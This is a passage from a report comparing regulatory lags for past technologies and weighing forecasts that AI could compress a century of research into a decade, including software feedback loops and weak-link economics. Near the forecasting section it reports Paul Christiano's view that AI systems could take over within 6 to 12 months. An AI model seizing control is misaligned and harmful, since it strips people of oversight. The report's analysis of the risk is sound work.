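| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1962, drug testing law | 5 | 1 |
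| CFCs, American aerosols | 1950 | 1974 | 1978, ban on most aerosols | 28 | 4 |
| CFCs, worldwide | 1950 | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 37 | 13 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1980 | 1974 (suspicion only) | 1976, research guidelines | Rule came first | 2 |

The insecticide DDT protected Allied troops from typhus and malaria before it went on general sale in 1945. Biologists soon reported dead fish and birds after spraying, but the public took little notice until Rachel Carson drew the evidence together in *Silent Spring* in 1962. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses in 1972.

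Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it within weeks. The drug had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it without better safety data. Even so, in 1962 Congress passed the quickest law in the table, which strengthened safety testing and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

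It was obvious without scientific research that cars killed people. Crashes killed about 20,000 people in the United States in 1925, and the government had called a national conference on street safety in 1924. But officials and manufacturers mostly blamed careless drivers and pedestrians, and no federal law set safety standards for the cars themselves until 1966.

Ignorance of the harm explains 24 of the 37 years that CFCs went without an international limit, and 17 of the 27 for DDT. It explains none of the delay over cars or leaded petrol, because evidence of harm emerged before they entered wide use or just as they did.

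All the American rules except the Atomic Energy Act date from 1962 to 1978, whether the evidence was one year old or nearly fifty. In that period President Nixon set up the EPA, and Congress created the agency that regulates car safety and gave the Food and Drug Administration stronger powers. Institutions can therefore speed up, but here they did so in a single period, after harm had accumulated for decades.

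### Recombinant DNA: a pause before any known harm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simpler method that many laboratories could use, which made the question of safety urgent.

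In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The precautions included sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

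The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of containment and banned the most worrying experiments, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its federal money. The NIH began relaxing them in 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated. American regulators approved the first drug made this way, human insulin, in 1982.

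According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article that tests Collingridge's dilemma against some forty years of cases, researchers are unusually easy to control because they depend on public money and belong to small networks whose members know each other. But the article leaves open whether the assessment of the danger was sound or the scientists were lucky. The guidelines also did nothing about people who ignored them. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to engineer more dangerous germs for weapons.

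### CFCs: a treaty before the proof

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a coolant for refrigerators. They were not flammable or poisonous, unlike the gases they replaced, which had killed families when refrigerators leaked. Manufacturers later also used them in aerosol cans and foam.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were so stable that they would drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine atoms, each of which could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from that light. They based this prediction on chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. Manufacturers disputed it, but many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays. The United States banned most sprays containing CFCs in 1978, while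 other uses of CFCs kept growing.

The framework treaty on protecting the ozone layer, signed in March 1985, did not limit production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it would support international limits. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Conclusive evidence that chlorine had caused the Antarctic loss came only after negotiators had agreed on the text.

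The negotiators had also arranged for regular reviews, so governments could tighten the limits as evidence and substitutes improved. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The agreement was close to what Collingridge had recommended, a decision that people could correct. Slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

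### Leaded petrol: a warning before wide use

Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol. General Motors wanted an additive to stop engines "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised the mixture. But General Motors and its partners stood to earn much more from tetraethyl lead, and in 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to produce it.

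In 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would settle in busy streets. When the Surgeon General, the head of the service, asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, and 35 more had severe neurological symptoms.

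The Surgeon General's conference on leaded petrol in May 1925 lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Industry speakers answered that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory hands. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to pay for long-term research. The government didn't, and the industry funded all the studies for the next 40 years.

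The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, looked for people with no exposure to lead to compare with workers who handled the additive. He found lead in other workers at the same plant, and later in Mexican villagers, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless. But his comparison groups had also absorbed lead from human activity. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson used Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies to estimate that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

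The industry's incentives then changed when General Motors decided to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970 by fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The EPA set limits on lead in 1973, a court struck them down, and an appeals court restored them in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Needleman, whose research linked lead to lower IQ in children, took a side in this dispute, so his account of the industry's motives deserves some caution, but the fall in blood lead is much harder to question.

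### What separated fast responses from slow ones

Having few decision-makers helps a society adapt only if they want the change. A few dozen biologists could pause genetic engineering because they shared the worry about its risks. DuPont's change of position made the CFC treaty much easier to reach. Ethyl also dominated its market, but it used that position to keep alcohol blends out of filling stations.

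Visible harm speeds up a response when people can connect it to its cause. Thalidomide's injuries were unusual enough for one doctor to trace them to a single drug. Lead lowered the test scores of millions of children, but by too little for any parent to notice. Car crashes were plainly visible, but they had many causes, and the industry could blame drivers.

How fast societies replaced a harmful technology depended less on whether a substitute existed than on who would profit from it. Alcohol blends prevented engine knock in 1921, but the companies that controlled the lead additive would have gained little by switching. By contrast, DuPont expected to sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

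*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that regulators act faster when they already understand how a harm occurs, even if the technology is new, and more slowly when scientists have just identified the mechanism. This fits the CFC treaty and the DDT ban well. It doesn't fit leaded petrol, which regulators were slow to act on even though physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Thalidomide is also an exception, because the response took only a year although nobody understood the mechanism.

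Faster discovery could shorten the time before a harm is known, which was most of the delay for CFCs and DDT. It would help much less in cases like leaded petrol, where experts at the 1925 meeting had already said what was likely to happen.

### Nuclear weapons: rules after use

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Early the next year the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep their results on chain reactions secret. A French team refused and published. In 1974 most biologists agreed to a similar request for restraint, but they were not expecting a war, and their rivals in other countries were not obviously about to build a weapon.

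In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that a uranium bomb was feasible and that its radiation would probably kill many civilians. The United States used two atomic bombs in August 1945, one uranium and one plutonium. A year later Congress put the technology under a civilian commission and forbade it to share secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

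An American proposal for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty probably still helped limit their spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and cost also discouraged countries from building them. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their own missiles until 1972.

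During those years people came close to nuclear disaster several times. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the officer Vasily Arkhipov reportedly talked a Soviet submarine captain out of using a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

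Eighty years without nuclear war make a very high annual risk unlikely, but they don't prove that the rules made the world safe. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still have been about 45 per cent (0.99 to the power of 80). At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 9 per cent. We can't tell from the record alone whether the danger was well managed or whether it was moderate and the world was lucky.

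### How far to trust the measure

The technologies in the table are there because they became famous, and most became famous because something went wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has the same limitation, since it collects the histories of known hazards. Its earlier volume found that in many cases adequate information existed well before regulators acted, but it never reached the right people or was not believed. This finding shows how late responses happen but not how common they are, because histories of regulation leave out technologies such as the transistor, which caused no comparable trouble and needed no new law.

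Law is only one form of adaptation. Allenby's *Governance and Technology Systems* describes how each American railway company once kept its own time, so that Buffalo had three station clocks and Pittsburgh six. The companies agreed on common time zones in 1883, and Congress gave them legal force in 1918. The three-date measure would record a lag of decades for a problem the railways had already solved. For cars, it leaves out traffic lights, driving tests, and better roads and hospitals. Total American road deaths rose between 1921 and 1966 because people drove far more, but deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 to 5.5, before the federal safety act could have had any effect.

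Regulating a technology quickly can also be a mistake. In 1865 Britain set a speed limit of four miles an hour in the country for self-propelled road vehicles and required a person to walk ahead of each one. It kept versions of the rule until 1896. Marchant cites a 1958 American law that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not change the law until 1996.

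Rules can also shift people towards more dangerous technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that coal power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, more than three times the 4,000 eventual cancer deaths it gives for the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If strict nuclear rules kept coal plants running, they contributed to some of the deaths from coal.

But needless rules seem to be less common than critics suggest. In a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that proved not to exist. One was the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

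Finally, a long lag may be a choice. In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which saved lives, and in 1995 it repealed the limit because many drivers wanted to go faster. The long use of leaded petrol is harder to defend as a choice. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom Ethyl also paid as a consultant, wrote privately in 1925 that he could agree with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". He was weighing one good against another, as supporters of the speed-limit repeal did. But children suffered most of the harm from lead, and the public, which might have objected on their behalf, had heard almost nothing about alcohol as an alternative.

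## The argument that AI could fit a century of research into a decade

American regulators took 48 years to act on the first public warnings about leaded petrol. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the same delay would cover nearly five centuries of change at the old pace. Several AI developers and researchers expect a roughly tenfold acceleration, and their case depends on how quickly research effort would grow once AI could do research.

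### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known version of this argument is Dario Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (Manton, 2024) quotes his name for this, the "compressed 21st century". The five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The essay repeats his 2024 estimate that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, so his earliest date had moved later by roughly fifteen months, the time between the two essays.

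In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues for a large speed-up partly because a small number of scientists, often the same people repeatedly, make most of the important discoveries in biology. That suggests skill matters more than luck, and AI could supply much more of that skill. He argues against an even larger speed-up because extra intelligence brings decreasing returns. He expects slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions to hold AI back at first, and expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that decreasing returns will make this matter less than people imagine.

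According to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the essay, Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Since 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold pace as 100 years in one, his doubt seems to be about how soon such a pace could begin. He also called the pace he forecast "close to the limits of what society can absorb" without extreme turbulence. Some readers found the forecast too cautious, because he gave no reason why AI should stop improving once it was a little better than the best humans.

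These essays give reasons but no calculation, and their writer runs a company that sells AI. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published a calculation for the argument in 2025.

### From growth trends to a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by at most about 4 per cent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much as all the AI systems running at the time. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Less than three years later, a better model cost $0.04. Multiplying the two trends gives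 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort.

They describe this as 600 times as fast as human effort, but that figure comes from dividing one annual growth rate by another (2,400% by 4%). Doubling times give a fairer comparison. Human effort doubles in about 18 years and AI effort, on these figures, in about two and a half months, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as fast.

The 25-fold rate is probably too high as well. Genewein and colleagues point out that prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete, and they conservatively estimate that better algorithms alone give about a threefold gain a year. The 2.5-fold growth in computing power already includes better chips, so multiplying it by the fall in prices counts them twice. Using the threefold gain instead of the tenfold fall in prices, AI effort would grow about sevenfold a year.

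The next step is parity, the point at which AI systems together do as much research as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one. They then give two scenarios for the ten years that follow:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training runs | None | 2-fold a year |
| Gains from better algorithms | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
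| Growth in computing power for running AI | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| Growth in AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| Total over ten years | 10 million-fold (10^7) | 100 trillion-fold (10^14) |

The conservative column does not depend on the doubtful 25-fold rate, and it assumes that electricity shortages have stopped training runs from growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of recent efficiency gains and got the same 2.5-fold a year, although the plausible range was about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

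MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of research into a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten, which gives 10,000-fold. The increase in the conservative scenario is a thousand times larger than that, and they conclude that a century of research in a decade is more likely than not.

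### How large a rise is enough

The required rise follows from the idea production function, in which research effort S makes technology A grow at the rate c × S^λ × A^(−β). As before, λ reflects duplicated work and β the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Multiplying both sides by β × A^β turns the equation into a running total:

yearly increase in A^β = β × c × S^λ

While human effort grows steadily at a rate g₀, A^β grows at λg₀ a year, so an ordinary century multiplies it by e^(100λg₀), where e is about 2.718. Now suppose the growth rate of effort jumps to g₁. Adding up ten years of research gives:

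A^β after ten years ÷ A^β at the start = 1 + (g₀ ÷ g₁) × (e^(10λg₁) − 1)

A decade matches a century of research when these two multiples are equal. With λ at 1 and g₀ at 4 per cent, an ordinary century multiplies A^β by e^4, or about 55. The ten-year formula reaches 55 when g₁ is about 0.68, so effort roughly doubles every year and rises about 900-fold over the decade. This result does not depend on β, because the growing difficulty of finding ideas affects the ordinary century and the fast decade equally.

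The required rise grows quickly as λ falls:

| λ | Rise in effort needed over ten years | Growth in effort per year | Progress from a 10 million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold | 2.0-fold | about 310 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | about 280 years |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | 2.8-fold | about 220 years |

A lower λ makes the target smaller, since an ordinary century of human research also achieves less. But it reduces the value of a sudden, large increase in researchers even more, so the requirement rises overall.

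*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which imply TFP growth of 1.25 per cent a year. That multiplies TFP by about 3.5 over a century, roughly what the United States achieved over the last hundred years. The paper's figure is 600 rather than 2,700 because it assumes that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day and then grows by 40 per cent a year. If effort climbs smoothly from its present level, the early years contribute little, so the final level has to be higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their shortcut understates the requirement a little, and say that effort would have to grow by around 100 per cent a year, compared with 120 per cent from the formula above.

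These differences hardly affect their conclusion. A ten-million-fold rise is enough unless λ is below about 0.27, and they cite evidence that it is above 0.5. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade, even after training runs stop growing. If algorithms stopped improving too, computing power alone would raise AI effort only about 1,000-fold. That would still produce about a century of progress with λ at 1, or about 80 years with λ at 0.75.

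### The software feedback loop

The conservative scenario leaves out a software feedback loop, the possibility that worries many AI researchers most. In this loop, AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable or able to run on less compute, and the improved AI then finds more. Each round could quickly follow the last because no new chips are needed.

Such a loop can also slow down. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the first generation of automated researchers builds a second that performs twice as well, but the second builds a third that performs only 1.5 times as well, and the gains keep shrinking. Whether this happens depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of the total research effort so far yields more than one doubling of AI efficiency. That adds more than enough automated researchers to complete the next doubling in the same time,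 so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, each doubling adds too few researchers to keep up that pace, so progress slows.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive this threshold from the idea production function, applied this time to AI software alone. Once AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to A, the quality of the software, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of S gives:

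growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if r, the ratio of λ to β, is greater than 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three branches of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the branches, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with those values, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as today.

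That calculation needs considerable caution. The 90 per cent ranges for two of the three branches extend below 1, one of them as far as 0.38. A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Economists usually find the opposite, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. A likely reason for the high figure is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so the estimates attribute to researchers some gains that came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues accept that this could make the estimates of r too high. However, most estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. A software loop could also stall if experiments on larger models need proportionally more computing power, and the evidence on that is mixed.

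Tadepalli objects that r implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So Tadepalli splits the condition in two. AI must become efficient enough to supply ever more research labour from the same chips, and capable of an ever larger share of research tasks. If capability lags, the humans who do the remaining tasks limit progress. If efficiency lags, the same supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

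For capability, Tadepalli used tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. If research tasks vary in length much as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of this "time horizon" automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting ratio was 3.45, above the threshold of 1. The ratio for efficiency was only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the doubling that the threshold requires.

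In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs merely span the published evidence. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest gains did. MacAskill and Moorhouse had also put the chance at roughly even. This agreement adds little evidence, because the estimates draw on much of the same limited data about past algorithms.

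### Will AI effort reach parity, and will it count in full?

The argument for a century of research in a decade requires parity but not the feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop that growth. They accept that bigger training runs may bring smaller gains than before.

Slower growth alone would not delay parity much. If AI effort were 1 per cent of human effort today, it would catch up in 1.4 years at 25-fold growth a year and in 2.9 years at fivefold growth a year. If each AI "researcher" were worth only a tenth of what the calculation assumes, fivefold annual growth would make up the difference in about 1.4 years.

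But AI companies could already run a very large number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers if its models were as good as experts. That is twice the number of human researchers in the world, though allowing for large errors, the range is 2 million to 200 million. Parity therefore depends mainly on how good AI is at research, and the trend in the number of copies is a poor guide to when it will be good enough.

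The value of each extra copy may also fall as the number rises. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher formula, in which ideas do not get harder to find but growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. If that formula responds to a small increase in effort today as strongly as λ = 0.75 does, the result is:

growth rate ÷ today's growth rate = 1 + 0.75 × ln(effort ÷ today's effort)

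Tenfold growth then requires about 160,000 times today's effort. The conservative scenario would produce about 70 years of progress in a decade, and the aggressive one about 130. We can't tell from historical data which formula is right, because research effort has never grown by more than a small fraction of these amounts in ten years.

The best direct evidence comes from the AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. METR then spent 11 weeks studying the company's records and interviewing staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article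 on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The statistical range for this estimate was 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026, which would mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. It called that share very uncertain, and the public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out growth in training computing power as the cause. The scores combine tests that mostly have clear, checkable answers, so they could rise faster than the ability to do open-ended research. Even so, the acceleration was measured in a working laboratory and is large for a single year. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to set off a self-sustaining loop but are probably approaching that level.

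### Would the gains reach other sciences?

AI research suits automation unusually well. It takes place almost entirely on computers, its results are easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Chan and colleagues add that models now learn mathematics and programming largely by trying many answers and checking which ones succeed. In biology, checking answers is slower, noisier and more expensive. A software feedback loop could therefore make AI superhuman at AI research and mathematics long before it became equally good at designing drugs.

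MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not the slowest field. They argue that even if medicine and particle physics stood still, fast enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-based fields could add up to a century's worth of progress. They also expect AI to reuse old data and plan each experiment far more carefully.

The reply works if progress means the number of new ideas, but it is weaker if progress means TFP, which their model tracks, because an idea raises TFP only when it makes production better or cheaper. Fast-improving industries also tend to contribute less and less to overall TFP growth, as American farming did. Unless AI also speeds up progress in large sectors such as health care, construction and energy, most people's material lives could keep changing at close to the usual rate even if AI fit a century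 of mathematics into ten years.

The two main forecasts also differ about biology. Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up in biology and medicine, while MacAskill and Moorhouse say slow experiments would make progress less explosive in areas such as drug development. The forecasts agree more on the overall pace than on which fields would produce it. This matters for adaptation because new medicines, weapons and software each need different rules.

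### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Forecasters mostly predict when AI will be able to automate AI research. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI research speeds up dramatically in 2027. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median forecast of late 2029 for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 he brought that forecast forward to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

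In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and admitted serious weaknesses in their original method. That method extrapolated METR's time horizons, although nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

After METR's report on Anthropic, the group brought its forecasts forward much further. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group calculates that, if METR is right,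 AI's speed-up of AI research is about five months ahead of their 2025 scenario.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thought many people were overreacting to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. He reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress soon, thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and had called for a pause.

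Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the forecasts by comparing them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than either the 2025 scenario or extrapolations of METR's tests implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and many tasks in real research cannot be marked this way. Naam used little data from Anthropic and measured something different from METR, so the results do not directly contradict METR's findings. They are still a good reason to doubt that research moves twice as fast when benchmark scores rise twice as fast.

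Earlier forecasts have been wrong in both directions, but have more often underestimated the speed of progress. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, their combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. In February 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, put the arrival of the first general AI system in mid-2030. A month later, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that the time horizon of AI was doubling every seven months. METR's later figures put the doubling time since 2023 at about four and a half months. However, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI became more than a year later, and Kokotajlo's forecasts have shifted by about two years and then returned since 2025.

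Forecasts have moved so much that a single median conveys little. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Evidence since its publication in February has made a halt look less likely. Even if an AI system could replace the best AI researchers in 2027, that would be only the start of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. Their decade begins when AI matches human effort across research as a whole, including fields where it cannot check its answers on a computer.

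## What could slow the acceleration: experiments, trials and tasks that stay human

A computer can check many proofs in seconds, but a new drug has to work in patients and a new battery has to survive years of charging. If AI speeds up only the thinking, tests like these will take up a growing share of research time. Economists call essential tasks that are hard to speed up "weak links" because they limit the output of the whole process. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI early on and argued that growth may depend more on essential tasks that are hard to improve than on the tasks people do well.

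Computing is the clearest example of how tasks that stay human can limit the gains from automation. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

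### What free software would be worth

Economists describe weak links with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over all tasks of α × y^((σ−1)/σ)

Y is total output, y is the amount of each task that people and machines complete, and α is that task's importance. σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace the rest. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as the task becomes plentiful. Doing more of it then adds almost nothing, and the scarce tasks determine total output.

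Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks now account for a share s of all costs. Their terms disappear from the sum. In a competitive economy each task's share of the sum equals its share of costs, so the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Solving for Y gives:

output after ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table shows how much output would rise.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
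|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One-third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. In a talk in May 2026, Jones concluded that infinite software would make Americans just 2 per cent richer, which is the result when σ is 0.5. His essay also considered AI that replaced all cognitive labour, which he took to be half of all inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports his answer as a 19 per cent rise in GDP, which is the formula's result when σ is 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, the same AI would double the economy. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about the value of σ.

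*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3, based on studies that put the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines between about 0.3 and 0.7. These figures are upper limits for σ because they also reflect firms automating more tasks when wages rise. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of American business income going to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, although computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen. The evidence is good that σ is below 1, but it does not settle whether σ is 0.2 or 0.5.

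The formula also assumes that nobody changes tasks, but people whose work had become free could move to tasks that were still scarce. If half of all inputs moved with no loss of skill, the remaining tasks would have twice as many inputs. At a σ of 0.2, output would then be 2.4 times its original level, rather than 19 per cent above it. Programmers would need time to become nurses or electricians, so the gain would start near 19 per cent and grow as people retrained.

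American TFP rose about 3.5-fold over the last hundred years. At a σ of 0.3, for AI to match that by making tasks free, those tasks would have to account for about 95 per cent of costs if nobody changed jobs, or about 58 per cent if everyone could change jobs without loss.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti first used their model to work out where past growth came from. They found that machines improve at their tasks faster than people improve at theirs, by at least 3 percentage points a year, so growth comes mainly from handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving their existing machines, at least 87 per cent of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

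This result depends on how many tasks firms had automated by each date, which official statistics do not record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, a measurement they call "heroic". Halving the estimated rate of automation cut the minimum lead of machines over people in the business sector from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

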